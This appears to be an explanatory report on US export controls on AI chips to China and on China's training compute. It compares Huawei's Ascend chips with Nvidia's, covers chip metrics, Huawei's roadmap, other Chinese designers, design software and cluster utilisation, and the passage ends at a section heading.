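# Chinese AI chips and the difficulty of denying China training compute

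## What training compute is and what the export controls restrict

Since 2019 the United States has restricted, or pressed its allies to restrict, the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the memory that goes into them and the machines that make them. Most of the rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave a military reason for the controls, saying that models trained on advanced chips can help to design and operate weapons and surveillance systems. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, described a broader aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, the most capable models of their day, whether for military or civilian use.

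Training compute means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or the chips that can supply them. Whether the export controls work depends on how much training compute Chinese developers can reach and how much more they would have without the controls. An analyst can estimate the first quantity by adding up the chips that China makes, buys under licence, smuggles in and rents abroad. Nobody can observe the second, because it depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls and what Beijing would have allowed. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes reports that Chinese regulators approve some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also takes Chinese ones, so part of any shortfall may result from Chinese policy rather than US controls.

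According to Tang and Tran, the United States has not settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its advance or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. If China trained the same models two years late, the controls would have failed at the first aim but succeeded at the second.

### Training, inference and the number of chips

To train a model, a computer repeatedly runs text or other data through a neural network, measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to reduce the error. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. Developers measure the computation for both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per active weight per token (a word or piece of a word), while inference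 takes about 2. Training a model with a trillion active weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, was Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, and the models of late 2026 may well have taken more. An H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use for comparison, can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If a developer gets 40% of that peak, one H100 would need about 40,000 years for a run of Grok 4's size, and finishing in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s.

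A frontier model is too big for a single chip's memory, so engineers split the weights and the data among many chips, which must exchange results at every step before the next can begin. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of chips. At that scale, Epoch AI explains, communication takes up a growing share of the time, leaving the arithmetic units idle. The number of chips therefore sets an upper limit on training compute, and how close a developer gets to it depends on the links between the chips and on the software.

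A developer with too few chips can train for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to expect that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Training for nine months instead of 100 days would cut the 146,000 chips needed to about 54,000. That is a one-time reduction of less than a factor of three, while the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

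A developer also doesn't use all its chips for one big training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* divides the use of chips into research, training and inference, and a company with paying customers cannot stop inference for three months to free up chips for training. A country's chips can support a frontier training run or a popular chatbot, and a country that is short of chips has to choose between them more often.

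### The parts of an AI chip and the industries behind them

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon or the whole packaged device. Here, an AI chip is the packaged device, which has four main parts.

- The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Foundries cannot print one much larger than about 850 square millimetres, which is why newer AI chips contain several.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. It holds the model's weights and feeds them to the logic die.
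- The interposer is usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. The logic dies and the HBM sit on it side by side, connected by thousands of very short wires that an ordinary circuit board could not accommodate.
- The package holds all of this together and connects it to the rest of the computer.

Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A shortage of any one part stops production, so a company with plenty of logic dies but no HBM cannot make finished AI chips.

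Different industries supply these parts, and each has few firms at its leading edge. A designer such as Nvidia, or Huawei in China, lays out the circuits with specialised design software, most of it from American suppliers. A foundry, which manufactures chips designed by others, prints the logic dies. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the leading Chinese one is SMIC. HBM comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to catch up. TSMC or a packaging specialist then assembles the parts. The factories rely on equipment from toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China*, also counts specialised materials among the inputs, such as photoresists (light-sensitive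 coatings) and photomasks (the stencils for the circuit pattern). This concentration gives export controls their leverage, because a few governments have authority over most of the suppliers a new entrant would need.

How good a logic die can be depends heavily on the process node, a generation of chip manufacturing named in nanometres. A lower number means denser transistors and so more arithmetic units in the same area. The names no longer match any real length on the chip, so comparing densities is safer. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's 3-nanometre N3P node fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best node in mass production.

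The gap comes largely from lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the silicon with ultraviolet light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so they can print much finer features. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. A foundry with only DUV machines can still make fine features by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but each extra pass takes machine time and can introduce errors, which lower the yield, the share of dies that work.

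### Measuring chips: TPP and the H100-equivalent

To control chips by performance, BIS needed a number that works for any design. Its answer is total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation computes D = A × B + C, and these operations make up most of the work in a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Data sheet speeds already include this factor, so one only has to multiply them by the number of bits. For the H100 with 16-bit numbers, that gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 runs twice as fast but the number of bits is halved, so the result is the same.

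Anyone estimating a country's compute should follow the BIS rules for measuring a chip's performance. BIS counts the speed for dense calculations, not the "sparse" speed that manufacturers often advertise, which applies to calculations that skip zeros and is often twice as high. Using the sparse figure by mistake can double the estimate. BIS also adds up the performance of all the processing units in the chip and, if different bit lengths give different results, uses the highest.

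The main limit for data-centre chips is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, equal to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is just above it at about 4,990. Since October 2023 there has also been a limit on performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the logic dies made on modern nodes. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest category if its density reaches 5.92. Without the density limit, a seller could ship many small, efficient chips, each below 4,800, for the buyer to connect. A second, lower band starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, falls just below that threshold with a TPP of 2,368.

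Analysts also use TPP to compare different chips. Epoch AI divides a chip's TPP by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips to get H100-equivalents, or H100e. Huawei's Ascend 950, which does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, has a TPP of 8,000 and counts as half an H100e. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100e by Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate. The newest US rule, on rented computing power, sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

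H100e is based on chips' rated speeds, though, and it misleads in at least two ways. First, it can credit a chip for 4-bit arithmetic, although developers still do most training with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's B300 does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 H100e. At 8 bits it runs at about a third of that speed, and its TPP would be 36,000, or 2.3 H100e. The official figure therefore overstates the newest chips' training performance. It also somewhat overstates the American advantage, because American companies own most of these chips.

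The second problem is that TPP leaves out memory, links and software. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100e, but it has more and faster HBM and does many jobs faster. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened a path for H200 sales to China, limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, evidently because BIS saw this problem. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips, by contrast, deliver less in practice than their H100e rating suggests, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

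### How US law reaches foreign-made goods

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some items made abroad. Controls on exports from the US alone would achieve little here, since the leading foundry is in Taiwan and most HBM comes from South Korea. A foreign-made item must meet two conditions to be covered. The first is that it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The second concerns where the item is going or who will receive it. BIS has written several versions of the rule, each with its own list of products and its own destinations or customers.

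If a Chinese company designs an AI chip with a TPP above the limit of 4,800 and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a US licence, which BIS will normally refuse. The rule applies because TSMC makes the chips with American tools, even though neither the design nor the chips pass through the United States. TSMC has good reason to comply, because BIS can fine it or cut it off from the American equipment, parts and software that its factories could not run for long without. Practically every advanced foundry uses such tools, so the rule covers practically every advanced chip. The version of the rule for AI chips now applies whatever country they are going to, and Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope in its rule of November 2026.

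The controls' weak point is that a foundry may not know who its real customer is or what the dies it makes will be used for. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS therefore told manufacturers to presume that certain advanced logic dies are meant for controlled AI chips unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The Entity List restricts sales to particular customers. It names foreign persons and organisations that the US government believes are involved, or might become involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests. Anyone who wants to send them listed items needs a licence, even for goods that other Chinese buyers can get without one. BIS put Huawei on the list in May 2019, and a year later it wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule specifically for Huawei, which cut off the company's access to TSMC. The list now matters less for the most advanced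 AI chips, because selling those to any company headquartered in China requires a licence. It matters more for chipmaking tools and components, where a factory with a new name may be able to buy what its listed sister company cannot.

BIS tried to close that route in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. BIS suspended it within weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027, and until then the restrictions on a listed company do not automatically cover its subsidiaries. BIS made 143 additions to the list in March, September and October 2025, but none in the first half of 2026.

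### The controls by date

| Date | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EUV machines | The Dutch government, under US pressure, withholds ASML's licence to ship to China |
| 2020 | Huawei's loss of TSMC | The foreign direct product rule for Huawei ends TSMC's work for the company |
| October 2022 | First chip and tool rules | Licences required for advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and tools for advanced nodes |
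| October 2023 | Revised chip and tool rules | New limits on TPP and performance density; more countries covered, and Chinese companies abroad |
| December 2024 | HBM controls | Licences required for HBM sold separately from AI chips |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing of AI chips; never enforced, mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
| January 2025 | Foundry rule | Foundries must presume that certain advanced logic dies are for controlled AI chips |
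| April–July 2025 | H20 ban and reversal | Sales to China stopped, then allowed again |
| January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips, up to 50% of US volume |
| May 2026 | Subsidiary guidance | BIS confirms that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences wherever they are |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences required for chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP |

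These dates may not match changes in Chinese supply, because a rule's publication and its effect can be years apart. The AI Diffusion Rule caused an uproar, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, so estimates should not credit it with keeping many chips out of China. The May 2026 entry refers to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that the requirement had existed since 17 November 2023. BIS issued the guidance after exporters asked whether it was still enforcing the requirement, and some foreign subsidiaries may well have bought chips between those dates.

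Sellers also adapt to the controls. The October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same arithmetic speed as the restricted chips, and sold them to China legally until BIS dropped the data-exchange condition a year later. The government has also loosened its policy at times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how it stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July and then announced a 15% fee on them. Six months later, BIS opened the H200 to licensing, a chip with more than six times the H20's TPP.

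None of these measures takes back the DUV machines China already owns. China bought them for years before the controls and could still buy many types afterwards. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has several hundred of these machines and that they can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026.

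## Assessing the AI chips that Chinese firms design

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, does only about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 when both use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Huawei rates the chip at 2 PFLOPS, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers. (One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, or 1,000 TFLOPS.) The H100 does about 1 PFLOPS with 16-bit numbers and 2 with 8-bit numbers. Comparing headline figures without checking that they use the same number of bits can easily produce an error of a factor of two.

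### How to compare two chips

Four figures from the specification sheet matter most.

- Arithmetic speed means little without the precision, the number of bits in each number. For training, the speeds to compare are those at 8 and 16 bits.
- Memory size determines how much of a model fits on one chip. Training takes several times as much memory as the weights alone, because the chips also store the corrections to the weights and a running record of earlier corrections.
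- Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the memory can feed the logic die, in terabytes a second (TB/s). If it is too low, the arithmetic units wait.
- Power, in watts, limits how many chips a data centre can run on its electricity supply.

Claims about Huawei's Atlas 350 show how a performance comparison can be mislabeled. The Atlas 350, which Huawei began selling in March 2026, is a plug-in card with a 950PR, the 950DT's sister chip. Reports credited it with 2.8 times the performance of Nvidia's H20 at 4 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* points out that nobody can verify this, because the H20 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which has no 4-bit arithmetic units. At 8 bits, which both chips support, the card does 804 TFLOPS according to *Ascend 910*, a set of technical notes that draws on Huawei's white paper. The H20 does 296. The ratio is 2.7,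 so the reported figure was about right for 8-bit performance but was wrongly described as 4-bit.

The H20 is also a weak chip to compare against, because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to about 15% of the H100's to stay under the American limit. But the H20 kept 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, nearly three times the card's 1.4 TB/s, so it should be faster on work that depends mainly on memory. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relays a figure of 600 watts for the card's power draw, about 1.5 times the H20's. At that power, the card would deliver 1.3 TFLOPS per watt at 8 bits, compared with 2.8 for the H100.

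Companies also advertise tokens per second, which is harder still to interpret. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, claims that its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens a second per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300 systems, which use the B300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). But MiniMax compared different models, and a model with fewer active weights produces more tokens on any chip. Software can matter even more. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

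### Huawei's chips up to the 950

Huawei launched the Ascend line in 2019 with the 910, which TSMC manufactured. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei released the 910B, which has 64 GB of memory. The 910C puts two 910B chips into one package and went into mass production in early 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the 910C's speed as 800 TFLOPS at 16 bits, about 80% of the H100's, and its memory as 128 GB with 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth.

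Accounts differ on who made the 910C's logic dies. *Ascend 910* names SMIC, while Epoch AI cites a teardown that found dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea. Both may be right for different batches. A 910C with foreign parts is evidence of what Huawei can design, but it is little evidence of what China can manufacture.

The fastest version of the 950 does 547 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 800 for the 910C. Huawei gave the 950 much smaller logic dies, probably because SMIC can make more working ones that way. But the 950 also supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C lacks. A developer training in 8 bits could get up to 1,034 TFLOPS from a 950DT, while a 910C would have to train in 16 bits at 800. The 950 is rated at 0.5 H100-equivalents and the 910C at 0.8, so an analyst can't multiply Huawei's total shipments by a single rating and needs to know the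 mix of chips.

Even the 950DT comes in several speeds. Chipmakers often switch off faulty cores and sell the dies as slower versions. *Ascend 910* lists 950DTs with 36, 32 and 28 cores, and only those with 36 reach the advertised 2 PFLOPS. The Atlas 350's 950PR has 28 cores and reaches 1.56 PFLOPS, 22% below that figure. An estimate that assumes every 950 runs at the top speed is therefore an upper limit.

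### Why the 950 comes in two versions

The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies but different memory. The PR has up to 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s and the DT up to 144 GB at 4 TB/s. Huawei designed the PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, and the DT for decode, the stage in which it generates the answer one token at a time.

Decode needs far more memory bandwidth than prefill. If a model has 37 billion active weights, the number Tom's Hardware gives for DeepSeek's V4, and each is stored in 8 bits, the hardware has to read 37 GB from memory to generate one token. This takes one chip about 9 milliseconds at 4 TB/s and 23 at 1.6 TB/s. The arithmetic, about 74 billion operations, takes a 1-PFLOPS chip less than a tenth of a millisecond. Operators reduce the idle time by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight it reads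 for all of them. In prefill, the chip can apply each weight to thousands of prompt tokens, so slow memory delays it much less.

Epoch AI traces the two versions to the shortage of HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shortage is so severe that Huawei tells some clients to find their own HBM. At the start of 2026, the memory maker CXMT produced too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, but it made plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory. Huawei calls the memory in both versions HBM, but a purported picture of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks that the PR uses something close to LPDDR and that Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the DT.

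Converge Digest lists training as a use for the 950DT but not for the 950PR. The 950PR does arithmetic almost as fast as the 950DT, but it has half the H100's memory bandwidth, so it would often sit idle during a training run. Estimates of training compute should count the two versions separately.

### Why Huawei added the SIMT programming model

Earlier Ascend chips used SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which each instruction works on a whole block of numbers and the programmer has to arrange the data in suitable blocks. The 950 adds SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), which lets the programmer write code for one item while the chip runs many copies of it in parallel. The hardware keeps track of copies that take a different branch.

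Nvidia's CUDA software uses SIMT, so developers can adapt programs written for Nvidia chips to the 950 more easily, though they still have to move them to CANN, Huawei's own software. The 950 can also fetch data from memory in pieces of 128 bytes, down from 512, so a program that needs only 128 bytes no longer has to load four times as much. Epoch AI notes that supporting SIMT takes up space on the logic die and that Huawei added it even while shrinking the dies. Huawei evidently gave up some arithmetic speed so that more people could program the chip.

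### The gap with Nvidia

The table shows the fastest version of each chip, with speeds in TFLOPS for dense floating-point calculations.

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available from | 2025 | Early 2026 | Late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Speed at 16 bits | 800 | 486 | 547 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Speed at 8 bits | Not supported | 919 | 1,034 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Speed at 4 bits | Not supported | 1,784 | 2,007 | Not supported | 13,500 |
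| Memory (GB) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |

The B300 is 6.7 times as fast as the 950DT at 4 bits but 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits, and it has twice the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly sevenfold gap per chip uses the 4-bit figure, which overstates the gap for most training. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, overrates the 950PR by placing it between the H100 and the H200. The 950PR has less than half the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth of either. Only its memory size falls between theirs (the H200 has 141 GB).

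Epoch AI also measures the gap in years, by looking up when Nvidia first shipped a chip as fast as a given Ascend. It finds that Huawei trails by three to four years and will until at least 2030. The 950DT, which is slower than an H100 from 2022, is at the upper end of that range.

### The roadmap to 2029

In April 2026, slides by Huawei (2026) still showed a single Ascend 960, due in the last quarter of 2027. At its annual conference in September, the company split the chip into two versions and moved both release dates earlier.

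| Chip | Date in the 2025 plan | Date as of September 2026 | Planned performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960DT | Late 2027 | First quarter of 2027 | 2 PFLOPS at 8 bits, 4 at 4 bits |
| 960PR | Late 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | Twice the 4-bit speed expected earlier |
| 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 4 PFLOPS at 8 bits, 8 at 4 bits; 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | Not included | 2029 | – |

The 960's speeds come from the 2025 plan, but they are consistent with the September announcement, in which Huawei described a system of 4,096 chips with 8,000 PFLOPS at 8 bits, or just under 2 PFLOPS per chip. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR improves performance at 4 bits. That improvement will mostly help inference. Peddie (2026) warns in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the announced numbers still need to be confirmed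 by a data sheet.

On its new schedule, Huawei will match the H100's 8-bit speed in early 2027, more than four years after Nvidia began shipping that chip. Under the old schedule, the gap would have been about five years. The 970 should come close to the B200 four years after the B200's release in late 2024. Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth. If the 960DT doubles the 950DT's 4 TB/s, as planned in 2025, it will match the B200's bandwidth just over two years after that chip's release.

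Epoch AI expects Nvidia's per-chip lead at 4 bits to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin generation replaces Blackwell. This forecast seems to assume the 950 will still be Huawei's best chip. Nvidia's lead over a 960DT at 4 PFLOPS would be about nine times, which is still larger than its lead today.

Huawei may also miss its targets. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the fourfold gain from the 950 to the 970 has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. An earlier launch also does not add production capacity. Huawei has already shelved a global rollout because it can't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

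### The other designers and their market shares

The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites a May 2026 Morgan Stanley forecast that Huawei will hold 62% of China's domestic AI chip market in 2026, Cambricon 14%, and Baidu and Alibaba about 5% each. Other firms, including Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren, will share the remaining 14% or so.

TrendForce's forecast covers China's whole AI server market, including foreign chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the forecast gives Chinese chip suppliers 56% of the market in 2026, chips designed by Chinese internet companies 23%, and foreign suppliers 21%, down from 34% in 2025. Internet companies would thus account for 29% of the Chinese-designed part. Under Morgan Stanley's figures, that share would be only 24% even if every chip outside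 Huawei and Cambricon came from an internet company. TrendForce and Morgan Stanley probably count different things, such as servers and sales.

Neither forecast measures compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce. Calculating the Chinese total from an estimate for Huawei means multiplying by 1.25 with Epoch AI's share, but by 1.6 with Morgan Stanley's, which makes the total almost 30% higher.

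The smaller designers generally publish less about their chips than Huawei does, so analysts often have only a ratio between one chip's performance and another's. Cambricon sells the Siyuan 590 and 690. In Morgan Stanley's data, the 690 and Huawei's 950 cards produce 50% to 150% more tokens per second than the H20, but the comparison depends heavily on the model and software. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, claims that the Zhenwu M890 has three times the performance of its previous chip, but the claim means little without a stated precision. Baidu designs the Kunlun series and uses it for its own services.

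Moore Threads, founded in 2020 by Nvidia's former China executive Zhang Jianzhong, makes the MTT S5000. MetaX, started by former AMD engineers, makes the C500, which has 64 GB of memory. Hygon, whose processors began with a licence from AMD, makes the DCU line of accelerators, which can run software written for AMD's chips. Biren became known for its 2022 BR100 chip, which has a 16-bit speed of 1,024 TFLOPS on paper.

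### From general GPUs to chips specialised for AI

Nvidia and the Chinese firms Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren sell GPUs, which began as graphics processors and can run almost any program that splits into many parallel parts. Huawei, Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba mostly sell more specialised chips, often called ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). These use more of their area for multiplying matrices and leave out circuits that neural networks rarely need. This can help a designer who can't use the densest manufacturing process get more AI arithmetic from the same silicon.

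The dates only partly support The Next Web's claim that US export controls caused the shift. Cambricon has designed AI chips since 2016 and Huawei launched the Ascend line in 2019, years before BIS restricted AI chips in general. The controls created customers for such designs by taking the best GPUs off the market. The two types are also becoming more alike. Huawei's adoption of SIMT makes the 950 more like a GPU, while Nvidia's GPUs do most of their AI arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices.

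Specialisation is a bigger handicap in training than in inference. Researchers keep changing the structure of their models, and a new kind of operation may run badly on a chip whose designers didn't foresee it. A company that runs one finished model for millions of users can tune its software to the chip once. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more Chinese chips for inference. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Using Chinese chips for inference can also add to training compute by freeing Nvidia chips for training.

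### Whether design talent is a constraint

A common view is that China has enough good chip designers and that only manufacturing holds it back. The best evidence is the chips that Chinese companies designed while TSMC could still manufacture for them. Huawei's 910 of 2019 had a 16-bit speed of 256 TFLOPS, twice that of Nvidia's best chip at the time, the V100. Biren was only three years old when it presented the BR100, which was slightly faster on paper than the H100 even though it used an older TSMC process. TSMC reportedly suspended production for Biren after the October 2022 rules. These speeds are the makers' own peak ratings, so they don't show that the chips would have trained models as well as Nvidia's.

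Huawei is also designing its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a design with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce. This is evidence of design skill, but someone still has to manufacture the memory.

The 950 fits the common view less well. It gets 547 TFLOPS at 16 bits from about 800 square millimetres of logic die, while the H100 gets 989 from 814. SMIC's process is less dense than the one TSMC used for the H100, but by much less than half, so density explains only part of the gap. Manufacturing probably explains some of the rest, since inferior transistors have to run more slowly to stay within the same power. But Epoch AI lists the design of the tensor cores and data paths among the reasons for Nvidia's lead over the 950, and Huawei used part of the die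 for SIMT. Design therefore seems to account for some of the gap, though outsiders can't say how much.

Chip design is still unlikely to be the main constraint. With access to TSMC's current processes, Huawei could probably close much of the gap within a generation or two, whereas it would gain much less from a better design team if it still had to use SMIC's process.

### Design software

Chip designers rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it for errors before manufacturing begins. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business with American roots, supply most of this software in China and elsewhere. Chinese designers depend on these companies most at advanced nodes, where the software must model the foundry's process very closely.

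In May 2025, during a trade dispute, the Commerce Department told the three companies they needed export licences to sell EDA software to China. It lifted the requirement in early July as part of a deal that also covered Chinese exports of rare earths. The episode was too short to show what a lasting ban would do. Customers can usually keep using installed programs until their software licences expire, so the damage would build over a year or more as they went without updates and support.

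Some restrictions remain. Since 2022, BIS has required licences for software used to design gate-all-around transistors, which are used in the newest processes and which Chinese foundries can't yet mass-produce. Because Huawei is on the Entity List, it has also needed a licence to buy American EDA software since 2019, but it has still designed the 910B, the 910C and the 950. In 2023 it announced that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for nodes of 14 nanometres and above. SMIC makes the 950 on a finer node, so Huawei has either improved those tools or kept using older or unlicensed American ones.

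Empyrean, the best-known Chinese EDA company, is strongest in software for analogue circuits and display panels. Its tools cover only some of the steps needed to design a large digital chip. BIS put the company on the Entity List in December 2024. Better Chinese tools will matter more if Huawei carries out its plan to stack logic dies, because the software will then have to divide circuits between layers and predict how the layers heat one another. Epoch AI counts EDA among the technologies that need significant advances before Huawei can reach its 2031 density target.

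## Judging whether Chinese chips can train large models together

Chinese companies have trained large language models from scratch on Chinese chips since at least January 2024. The first was reportedly the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). The largest such runs with published figures took about 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. How much larger these runs can get depends partly on how well the chips work together, because a training cluster always delivers less compute than its chips could deliver separately.

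### Why a cluster delivers less than its chips

Engineers divide a model among chips in several ways at once.

- In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication and combine their partial results before starting the next one.
- In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group, as on an assembly line.
- In data parallelism, complete copies of the model work on different text and average their corrections to the weights after every step.

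All three make chips wait. Huawei's Pangu Team gives figures for one pipeline in *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a paper on training a model with 135 billion weights on 8,192 Ascend chips. The team ran 128 copies of the model, each split into 8 stages. At the start of a step, the eighth stage has nothing to do until the first piece of text has passed through the other seven. At the end, the early stages wait in turn. With p stages and n pieces of text per copy, the idle share of the time is

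(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n).

For most of the run, each step used 2,048 pieces of text, or 16 per copy, which would have left the chips idle for 7/23 of the time, or 30%. The team cut this to 6.8% by dividing each stage into six smaller parts, so that later chips could start sooner. Bigger clusters increase the idle time. If twice as many copies had shared the same text, each would have had 8 pieces, and without the finer division the chips would have been idle 47% of the time.

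Chips also break down, and in most large training systems one failed chip stops all the others. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites an average of about three hours between failures on the 16,384 Nvidia chips that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), conventional recovery stalls training for 10 minutes, which would take a third of that half hour. The paper's method lets the unaffected copies of the model keep training and reduces the stall to 3 minutes. The problem may be worse for Huawei, whose chips tended to have many defects as of 2025, according to Blablová and Rahman.

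### Calculating utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. Its full name is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. Using the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per active weight per token, it is

utilisation = (tokens per second × 6 × active weights) / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to aim for more than 40% and to look for faults below 30%.

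Reported utilisation figures can be hard to reproduce. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei reports 30% utilisation for a model with 39 billion active weights, trained at 1.46 million tokens a second on about 6,000 Ascend chips. By the formula, each chip did 57 TFLOPS of useful work. The paper discusses the Ascend 910B, which Blablová and Rahman list at 376 TFLOPS, and that gives a utilisation of only 15%. Huawei may have counted work that the rule of thumb leaves out, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, or used a slower version of the chip as its baseline. An estimate of training compute should start from tokens and active weights where a developer publishes them, since neither depends on how the developer defines utilisation.

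A chip with lower utilisation can still be faster. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% on Nvidia's B300, or 18% when restarts are included. At 21%, a B300 delivers 473 of its 2,250 TFLOPS. A 910B would deliver less than half as much, 196 TFLOPS, at the 52% utilisation Huawei reports for Pangu Ultra. Faster chips are harder to keep busy because the network and memory have to supply them with more data each second.

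### Linking more chips to make up for weak ones

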